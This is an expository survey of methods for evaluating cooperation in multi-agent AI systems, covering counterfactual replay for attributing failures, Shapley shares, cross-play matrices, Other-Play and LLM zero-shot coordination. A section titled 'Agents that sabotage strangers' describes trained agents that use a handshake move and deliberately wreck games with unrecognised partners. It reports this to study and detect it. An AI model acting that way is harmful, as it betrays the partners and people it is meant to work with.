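Changing the user model raised HyperCLOVA's success rate by 27 points and GPT-5.1's by less than one, which reversed their order. An evaluator who used only GPT-4.1 as the user when comparing HyperCLOVA's default and no-user results might have blamed the agent for difficulties that disappear with a different user. A scripted user would at least make clear which instructions the agent has to give and which replies it will get.

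### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the zero-cost sharing experiment on newer models, or with one tested agent among scripts. The eight models all date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how current models share information. The doubts about the method apply to newer models too, so repeating the experiment with ten copies of a new model in the same four conditions would not resolve them.

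Later work on related tasks doesn't fill the gap. *CoopEval* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and other newer models, but it uses social dilemmas in which helping lowers a model's own payoff, so a model that refuses may simply be protecting that payoff.

*CooperBench* (2026) examines coding agents that work together and attributes their failures to a lack of ability. It reports that agents fail to pass on key information, don't do what they promised, and misjudge what their partners are doing. These conclusions come from reading and classifying records of failed runs, with GPT-5 doing the classification at scale. An agent that promises to send a file and never does could be forgetful or unwilling, and the record would look much the same either way. To tell which, an evaluator would have to make the promise easier to keep and see whether the agent then kept it.

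## Replacing the tested agent's own actions in a recorded run

If an agent promised to send a file and never did, an evaluator can go back to the point in the run where the agent should have sent it, send the file on the agent's behalf, and let the run continue. This reverses the design used so far, because the evaluator keeps the partners and replaces the tested agent, or just one of its actions, with an oracle.

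Replacing the whole agent gives the total cost of its play with those partners. If the oracle is a best response to them, that cost is the agent's regret. Replacing one action gives the cost of that action. For an action aₜ taken after history hₜ, the effect of a replacement a′ is

E[result | hₜ, a′] − E[result | hₜ, aₜ].

The partners have to respond to the new action, because their recorded replies were to the original one. A scripted partner applies its rule again, but a partner played by a language model may reply differently the second time for reasons unrelated to the change.

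The evaluator also has to decide whether the tested agent or the oracle finishes the run. The effect includes any later mistakes the tested agent makes if it finishes the run, while having the oracle finish shows only whether the run could still have succeeded.

### The earliest correction that rescues the run

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define a *decisive error* as the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn failure into success. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results from putting an ideal action a′ at step t and running all later steps again. Step t is a candidate if Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1. The first candidate is the decisive error, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent. (The paper's formula has success and failure the wrong way round, but its algorithm has them right.)

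No one has access to ideal actions in general, so the procedure uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose them:

1. The model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task.
2. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the whole solution.
3. The agents run the task again from that step to the end.
4. If they succeed, the step gets the label and the search stops. Otherwise the search moves to the next step.

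Zhang and colleagues also created failures by corrupting one step of a successful run. They produced over 2,000 labelled failures with the two methods and used these failures to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that identifies the responsible agent and step from the transcript alone.

The search can easily stop too early. DeepSeek-R1 has access to the solution, so its "correction" of a good early step may contain a useful hint. The agents may also succeed by luck. Suppose a restart with no real correction succeeds 5% of the time, and the real mistake is at step 11. The search tries ten harmless steps first, so the chance that it stops before reaching the mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

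### Resampling instead of correcting

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps all actions before a given step as recorded, resamples the same agent's action at that step, and lets the run continue, so it doesn't need an ideal action. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval, instead of a single success or failure.

Restarting a run at one step also redraws every later step, which complicates resampling. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent, which gets that step wrong 30% of the time, got it wrong in the recorded run.

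| Restart from | Steps drawn again | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 30% |
| Step 2 | 2 and 3 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 3 | 100% |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2, but resampling from step 1 only gives the agent another try at step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still has a clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. In this example that is step 2, while a search for the earliest successful restart would usually stop at step 1.

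The latest step at which a different action would have saved the run is not always the right one to blame either. If one agent writes faulty code and a second agent misses the fault in review, the latest such step is the review. An evaluator who wants to know where the fault came from has to look further back.

Shah's software can also force a particular action, change what the agent observed, edit its history, or switch to a different model from a given step onwards. The last option is the full reverse design, in which another agent takes over partway through. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small synthetic models with known causes.

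### Whether an imagined counterfactual can be trusted

Rerunning takes a lot of compute, so many methods have a language model read the transcript and judge which correction would have changed the outcome. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of a decisive error, but its judge never carries out the correction. Several other models review the judge's answer and vote.

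Most published accuracy figures come from Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs in which human experts marked one agent and one step as responsible for each failure. The table shows how often models from 2025 agreed with the experts when the models were not shown the correct solution to the task.

| Model | Hand-built systems: agent | Hand-built systems: step | Automatically built systems: agent | Automatically built systems: step |
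|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.4% | 6.9% | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 6.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |

The models named the right agent about half the time or more, but usually failed to name the right step. AgenTracer-8B had a clear lead only in naming the agent in hand-built systems. The step scores for those systems look like multiples of 1/58, so its step-score lead over Claude Sonnet 4 probably comes from a single run.

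Some of the errors came from how the experimenters presented the runs. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built systems from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), accuracy rose from 51% to 62% for agents and from 16% to 28% for steps when the judge could see each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Without the inputs, a judge can't tell whether an agent ignored a message or never received it.

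The experts' labels are also doubtful. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of them and judged 14 uncertain, including seven where they saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, while 56.1% were marked by just one. Models' ranked lists of suspect steps matched the experts' combined judgments far better than random lists did, and the paper concludes that benchmarks with a single correct answer underrate the models.

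Experts agree more when their task is narrower. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three annotators on practice runs and told them to pick the earliest point where a correction could help. All three picked the same point in 73.9% of 536 failures. But they too only imagined what the correction would do.

A method may score well against such labels without understanding the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, this rule did little better than chance.

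Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own customer-service data had such a step, defined as the first change to the database after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. In the other failures, the agent stopped while success was still possible, so by convention they labeled the point where it stopped. Under AgenTracer's definition, those runs could still contain a decisive error, because the agents can continue after the correction.

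### What happens when evaluators run the correction

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested 13 recent models by having them propose corrections to failed runs and then carrying out those corrections. The runs came from single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Each model chose one step in a run and an action to replace it. The experimenters restored the shop to its state before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, they did the same with the agent's original action another five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

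The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. In the control, restarting at a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a model that chose steps at random would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

In one run, an agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and send an email about it. The 13 models proposed quite different corrections.

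| Correction | Models | Successes out of 5 | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Correcting either of two steps could make this run succeed, so a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked the other wrong. The refund change proposed by Gemini 3.8 Flash did harm. These rates are rough because each comes from only five runs, but they could not be measured from the transcript alone.

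Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on agreement but eighth on repairs, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. The differences in repair scores were too small to rank the models reliably, so some of this mismatch is noise.

Some papers count corrections that were actually run together with corrections whose outcomes were only predicted. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried three replacements for each step and counted the step as responsible if any of them led to success. It reports "validated" repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). However, it reran only the programming tasks and used a model to predict the outcomes of the rest, which by the paper's counts make up 354 of the 555 repairs.

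Xia and colleagues object that replay can be unstable too, since changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination. The evidence partly supports them. Luan and colleagues found that the recorded failure recurred 68% of the time when they reran whole tasks, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and continued from there. Most runs in which it did not recur probably failed in some new way, because plain reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures within three attempts.

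A restoration can look perfect and still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of a state always behaved like one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result in this test, but they might in others.

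These problems are good reasons to repeat each rerun, include a control and check the restored state against the original run, but they don't make an untested judgment more reliable. A judge is still useful for deciding which corrections to try first. Ma and colleagues' method uses one this way, and it turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes on two sets of general assistant tasks.

### When two agents fail together

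Testing one correction at a time doesn't work when a failure has two causes. Suppose a report is right only if agent A supplies the correct sales figure and agent B the correct cost figure, and both figures are wrong. Correcting either one alone leaves the report wrong. If the other agent repeats its mistake in every rerun, AgenTracer's search finds no decisive error and adds no label, so the failure is left out of the data.

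If agents can change their behaviour in the rerun, the search may attribute the failure to only one of them, even if both made mistakes. Suppose A acts first, and B gets its figure wrong 40% of the time. Correcting A gives B another try, so the report comes out right 60% of the time. Correcting B leaves A's earlier mistake in place, so the report is never right, and A looks solely responsible because it acted first.

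The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members, deals with this by considering corrections in combination. The evaluator corrects the agents one after another, in every possible order, and assigns each agent the average change its correction makes to the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Agents not yet corrected repeat their mistakes.

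| Order of correction | Change from correcting A | Change from correcting B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each agent therefore gets half the responsibility. For n agents, let v(S) be the success rate when the agents in set S are corrected. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S of the other agents. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. The shares add up to the total improvement from correcting everyone.

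Equal shares don't show whether both agents need fixing. Suppose A makes a payment error and B, whose job is to check payments, misses it. Correcting either agent prevents the loss. Testing one correction at a time would attribute the full loss to each agent, which adds up to twice the actual loss. The Shapley value gives each agent half, just as it did in the report example, where both agents need fixing. An evaluator should therefore publish the success rate for each combination of corrections along with the shares.

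Shah tested the second kind of failure in a synthetic three-step run where the outcome was bad only if two specific steps both went wrong. The published total implies that each went wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing both steps would then cut the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, an improvement of 0.91, and each step's correct share would be half of that, 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for the irrelevant step.

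With ten agents there are 1,024 possible sets to correct, or 5,120 runs at five runs per set. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling random orders. An agent's share also depends on what replaces it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) averages an agent's contribution over the teams it could join, so it compares the agent with its absence rather than with an oracle. Under that comparison, a mediocre agent could receive a positive share and still account for most of the group's shortfall from perfect play.

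### From one failure to a tendency

A decisive error is one action taken after one particular history, and the agent might rarely repeat it. Canale and Soulis gave their agents two more attempts at each of 124 tasks they had failed. Only 78 tasks met the criterion of at least two failures in three attempts. For the rest, more than a third of the total, even a perfect diagnosis would have explained a mistake that the agent didn't reliably make.

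Counting decisive errors over many runs doesn't solve the problem either, because agents can make different numbers of decisions. Suppose that over 100 runs, agent A makes 600 decisions, 30 of them decisive errors, while agent B makes 50 decisions, 10 of them decisive errors. A causes three times as many failures, but its error rate is 5% and B's is 20%. These counts also leave out mistakes that a partner caught before they did damage, so an agent with careful partners looks better than it is.

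Combining correction with resampling helps to separate a slip from a habit. These success rates illustrate three possible results at one step:

| After a correct action | After redrawing the agent's action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | The recorded mistake was a slip |
| 90% | 10% | The agent usually makes a harmful choice here |
| 10% | 10% | Correcting this step alone makes little difference |

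Even the second result covers only one history, and it may reflect inability. To measure a tendency, the evaluator has to define the behaviour in advance and collect every occasion for it, in both successful and failed runs. The evaluator then redraws the agent's action on each occasion and counts the behaviour, whatever the final result. The occasions need to cover different tasks and partners. Running another agent on the same histories provides a comparison, and the workload and instruction controls from the sharing experiment test whether the agent could have acted otherwise.

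In that experiment, for example, an evaluator could present every request in the logs, answered or not, to the model again ten times with its original history. The share of requests the model grants to partners that had helped it and the share it grants to partners that had not would give two points on its response function.

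## Reading a cross-play table

Replaying requests from old logs only shows how an agent treats the partners in those logs. To cover more partners, evaluators often pair every agent in a set with every other and arrange the scores in a table called the *cross-play matrix*. Researchers made most published tables to compare training methods, so the tables give team scores from games in which all players receive the same reward. A table like this can help an evaluator work out whether a low score comes from the tested agent, its partner or the combination of the two, and it is much more useful for this than the single number that papers usually report from it.

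### The matrix and the gap

Let Mᵢⱼ be the average score when agent i is the tested agent and agent j is its partner. Each row then belongs to one tested agent and each column to one partner, and the diagonal contains the self-play scores. For n agents, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard summaries:

- mean self-play = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵢ
- mean cross-play = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ Mᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j
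- gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play

If the two seats in a game differ, for instance because one player moves first, the score for a pair is the average over both seatings, (Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ)/2.

Researchers usually take a large gap as a sign that agents depend on conventions from their own training. Here is an invented example with three agents:

| Tested agent | Partner P | Partner Q | Partner R | Row mean |
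|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| R | 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 |

Mean self-play is 80 and mean cross-play is 50, so the gap is 30. Every row mean and every column mean is 60, so no agent is better than another, either as the tested agent or as a partner. The score depends only on whether the two agents belong together.

A second set of agents has the same overall average:

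| Tested agent | Partner S | Partner T | Partner U | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| T | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| U | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Here mean self-play and mean cross-play are both 60, so the gap is 0. But replacing U with S raises the score by 20 points with every partner. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would miss that U is the weaker agent.

The gap can also be negative. For models A and B in the earlier example about asking and helping, it is 0.40 − 0.58 = −0.18.

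### Agent, partner and pair effects

The two tables are easier to compare after splitting each score into four parts:

Mᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + rᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean. The agent effect aᵢ is how much agent i raises or lowers the score with partners in general, and the partner effect bⱼ is how much agent j raises or lowers it as a partner. The pair effect rᵢⱼ is what is left over for that combination.

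This split comes from the *social relations model*, which the psychologist David Kenny and colleagues developed to study how people see and treat one another. In an example from *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, everyone in a group rates how much they like everyone else. One person's rating of another depends on how much the first person likes people in general, how much people in general like the second, and any special liking between the two. According to *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data*, researchers have since applied the model to migration between countries and bullying among classmates.

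For P, Q and R, all the agent and partner effects are 0. The pair effect is +20 on the diagonal and −10 elsewhere. For S, T and U, all the pair effects are 0, the agent effects are +10, 0 and −10, and the partner effects are the same. The score of T with S, for example, is 60 + 0 + 10 = 70.

The agent and partner effects cancel out of the gap, because every agent appears once on the diagonal and equally often off it. What remains is

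gap = [n / (n − 1)] × the mean pair effect on the diagonal,

which for P, Q and R is 3/2 × 20 = 30. The gap therefore can't reveal a weak agent. It can also miss incompatible pairs. Suppose four agents each score 60 with their own copy, and 80, 60 and 40 with the other three. The gap is 0 and all the row means are equal, although some pairs score twice as much as others.

People don't usually rate themselves, so Kenny's tables have an empty diagonal. An evaluator who wants to know how agents do with strangers should leave the diagonal out too, but the row means then need a correction. Without the diagonal, the means for S, T and U are 65, 60 and 55. S now leads U by only 10 points instead of 20, because S never has the benefit of S as a partner. *ARRMA*, a paper on behaviour in pairs, gives the corrected agent effect as

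aᵢ = [(n − 1)²Rᵢ + (n − 1)Cᵢ] / [n(n − 2)] − [(n − 1)/(n − 2)]G,

where Rᵢ is the agent's row mean, Cᵢ its column mean and G the overall mean, all without the diagonal. For S this gives (4 × 65 + 2 × 65)/3 − 2 × 60 = 10, which is the right answer.

The evaluator can then predict each agent's self-play score as G + aᵢ + bᵢ and compare it with the actual score. For S, T and U the predictions are exact. For P, Q and R the prediction is 50 and the actual score is 80, so each agent scores 30 points more with its own copy than expected from its results with other agents. The average of these differences is the gap, but the individual differences are more useful because they show which agents depend on their training partner.

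With few agents, the estimated agent effects vary more than the true ones, because each row mean still contains pair effects that have not averaged out. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, shows this with ratings from six people. The variance of their actor effects (the equivalent of agent effects) is 1.77. It rises to 1.89 if he treats the same data as groups of five, and to 2.11 with groups of four. Subtracting an estimate of the leftover pair effects gives 1.31 in all three cases. Kenny also warns that an evaluator with only one measurement per pair can't separate a pair effect from luck. In a simulated game, the evaluator can easily fix this by running each pair many times.

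These effects depend on what the table records. If it records team scores in a game with a shared reward and interchangeable seats, Mᵢⱼ equals Mⱼᵢ, so an agent's effect as the tested agent equals its effect as a partner. To study a disposition, the evaluator again has to record the tested agent's own behaviour in each cell instead of the team score. If each cell held the share of requests that the tested agent granted, model A's row would be 0.4 throughout and model B's would be 1, so the agent effects would show the difference that was missing from their self-play scores.

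### How Other-Play tries to close the gap

Other-Play, the training method Hu and colleagues introduced along with zero-shot coordination, addresses gaps that come from arbitrary choices. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table.

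| | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Choose 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Choose 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with the ten levers, each self-play run settles arbitrarily on one of the highest-scoring options, here action 1 or action 2. Agents from different runs then earn 2 points half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. If every agent had chosen action 3, every pair would have earned 1.

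Ordinary self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a relabelling of the game, drawn at random from those that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In this game, φ either does nothing or swaps actions 1 and 2. An agent that always chooses action 1 therefore trains with a partner that seems to choose action 2 half the time, and averages (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Action 3 earns 1 either way, so the agent learns to choose it. This costs 1 point in self-play, but the agent earns the same with any other agent trained this way.

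For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours of the cards, which raised the mean cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, as described earlier. Some arbitrary conventions survived. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and relabelling does not affect this rule because it treats all colours alike. When the agents also had to predict whether each card was playable, the mean score rose to 22.07.

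Other-Play also requires someone to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by learning a wider set of relabellings, including any that turn one successful way of playing into another equally successful one. Forkel and colleagues avoid relabelling altogether. They reward agents for keeping their choices random during training, and have them take their most likely action afterwards. For an idealised form of training, they prove that a strong enough reward of this kind leads to the same policy wherever training starts. But that policy can be poor, as it was in Yokai, a cooperative card game that depends on memory.

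### Unfamiliar situations

Agents may do badly with unfamiliar partners because their conventions are incompatible, but *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists two other possible reasons. Training may have produced a poor policy, or a good policy that fails in situations the agent never encountered in training.

Their Button Game isolates the second problem. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Even so, when Gessler and colleagues matched players from different pairs among ten trained by self-play, the new pairs failed, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs its own Alice used.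 A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then tested this explanation in the cooking game Overcooked. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from varied starting points. They created the starting points by pairing the agents with one another and saving every tenth state of the resulting games, then began later training games from those states. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents never trained with one another, but they practised in situations that other pairs had created. The table gives mean scores.

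| Kitchen layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The gap fell from 118 to 71, from 61 to 8 and from 104 to 44 in the three layouts where it had been large. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original gap came from unfamiliar situations. This is clearly right for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remained, but the gap is a misleading measure there because self-play also improved. Cross-play more than doubled, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations had been lowering the agents' scores. But the saved states came from games among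 the same ten agents that met in the test, so the improvement might be smaller with outside partners.

They also designed new layouts in which only one player can see the recipe. In Demo Cook, the other player has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses. In Grounded Coordination, the informed player can give up points to reveal the recipe. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, neither player can reveal it, but both learn whether a delivery was correct. Each cell below gives the mean self-play score, then the mean cross-play score, for the simple version of the layout. Penalties can make a score negative.

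| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Grounded Coordination | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |

Varied starts removed more than half of the gap in Demo Cook but almost none of it in Test-Time Protocol Formation, so similar gaps can have different causes even within one game. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, had the smallest gap in Demo Cook, but only because it did badly with every partner.

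### Agents that sabotage strangers

An agent may also have learned to sabotage games with strangers, which is a risk with methods such as BRDiv that reward low scores in mismatched pairs. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) explains how an agent can earn this reward without learning a new way to play. The agent opens with an identifying move, called a *handshake*, such as leaving a plate in an odd place in Overcooked. If its partner picks up the plate, the agent cooperates. Otherwise, it sabotages the game.

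Sarkar and colleagues observed this in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and both have to move at every step. They earn points by landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The researchers first trained one agent normally, then trained a second to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the first. In 16% of the games between the two agents, a player stepped off the line, which makes no sense under any convention.

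Their remedy, mixed-play, starts some training games with a mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing, then switches to self-play at a random moment. An agent that has seen a failed handshake may then still earn points by cooperating, and it would lose those points by sabotaging the game. At a moderate strength, mixed-play stopped the stepping off and raised the second agent's self-play score from 1.62 to the maximum of 2. The agent still scored only 0.20 with the first one, so the two had learned different conventions. At double that strength, the second agent played just like the first in 24% of their games.

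Saboteurs look like P, Q and R in a cross-play table, with high scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere. To distinguish them from agents with incompatible conventions, an evaluator could write a script that makes the handshake and then plays as a stranger would. If the score recovers, the agent was reacting to its partner's identity. Ordinary self-play never rewards failure with strangers, so sabotage is an unlikely explanation for most tested agents' low scores. It is a bigger risk when the evaluator uses partners generated by training that does reward such failure, because a saboteur used as a partner lowers every tested agent's score.

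### Not knowing the partner's conventions

Language models learn conventions from their training data, and different models can default to opposite ones. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light without losing points. Bob sees only the light. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

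As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean a cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog and called this "the natural convention". Gemini 3 Pro always used the same convention, so it did well with a copy of itself. Its failure with GPT-5.2 was partly poor judgment, because it wrote in its reasoning that the choice of convention was arbitrary and still passed up the guaranteed 5 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 32B, usually took the 5 points.

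More recent models do far better when they can write and test a program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model the rules of a game and two hours to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The models could test their programs only in self-play. The finished program played without help from the model. Each model produced six policies in separate runs, from differently worded prompts.

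In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also tested the policies with outside partners. One was the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows a published set of conventions that human players use, and the others were bots trained on records of human games. In a second condition, the models could read a description of the conventions while writing their policies. The table compares Claude Fable 5.1 with three kinds of trained agents. Off-belief learning stops agents from reading hidden meanings into a partner's past moves.

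| Policy | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Training that rewards randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions described | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

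Fable scored 14.87 with the convention-following bot without the description and 20.25 with it. Two copies of the bot score 21.05 together, so most of the original shortfall came from mismatched conventions rather than poor cooperation. With the description, Fable's score fell slightly when it played with the bots trained on human games, which may follow other conventions.

The description also changed how the models compared. When paired with the convention-following bot, the four main models scored between 7.42 and 14.87 without the description and between 18.21 and 20.25 with it. Claude Opus 5 dropped from second place to last. Most of the original differences therefore reflected how well the models played without knowing this partner's rules.

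However, the models already knew much about the conventions. When Chirra and colleagues quizzed them, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the conventions and 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. The description may therefore have helped partly by telling the models which conventions to use.

In the three OvercookedV2 layouts above, Fable's policies averaged 196, 134 and 172 points with policies from its other runs, at most 4 points below their self-play scores. In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, they averaged 7.0 in both self-play and cross-play, while Other-Play averaged 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. Policies by different models also worked well together. Prior knowledge of the tests probably doesn't explain much of these results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts, yet its policies beat all the earlier methods on them,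 and the models also did well on two new layouts.

The gap also depends on what the evaluator tells the models to do. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise self-play scores instead, the more capable models had higher self-play scores and larger gaps. The same model can therefore write policies that work well with unfamiliar partners or only with copies of themselves.

### Whether another random seed counts as a stranger

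In most published tables, the "strangers" are agents from the same program started with different random seeds. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) object that agents with the same architecture may share implicit knowledge about one another. A more demanding test pairs agents from different algorithms. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls this inter-algorithm cross-play.

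Wolski and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which different teams program the same algorithm independently. They made 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, varying details such as the type of neural network, the initial weights and the learning rate schedule, and trained each version with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 versions whose self-play score was below 5. For the remaining 11, the average score was 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) for pairs of agents from the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) for pairs from different versions.

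The result suggests that for Other-Play in Yokai, a partner trained from a new seed is about as unfamiliar as one trained with a new version of the program. If the two means were independent, the true difference could still be about 0.3 points, or 7% of the score. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. The same team also made all 22 versions, so the test doesn't cover differences in how separate teams might interpret a published description. The result may not hold for ordinary training either, since Forkel and colleagues found that changing a single setting, the reward for randomness, had a very large effect on cross-play.

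Even if agents trained with the same method are interchangeable, they can be poor substitutes for outside partners. In the Hanabi table, rewarding randomness cut the gap between seeds from 8.90 points to 0.05, but the agents did no better with the bots trained on human games and barely better with the convention-following bot. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in seed, not far below the 22.07 average for Other-Play agents of the same kind as the one tested. But people averaged 9.15 points with the self-play bot and 15.75 with the Other-Play bot.

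*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people. It describes a planned study in which 100 people will each play with four kinds of agent. The analysis will include an effect for each person, so that an agent doesn't get credit for its partner's skill.

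### Scores that share an agent

The 56 off-diagonal cells in a table of eight agents are not independent results, because each agent appears in 14 of them. One unusual agent can therefore change the average considerably. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the basic form of Other-Play, and leaving out the worst one raised the mean cross-play score from 15.32 to 18.28. This implies that the worst agent averaged only about 0.5 points with the other 11.

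Suppose the reward is shared, so that each score is μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + rᵢⱼ, where gᵢ is agent i's effect in either seat. If the agent effects have standard deviation s_g and the pair effects s_r, the variance of mean cross-play is

4s_g²/n + 2s_r²/[n(n − 1)].

With eight agents and both standard deviations equal to 10, the standard error is 7.3 points. Treating the 28 pairs as independent would give 3.3.

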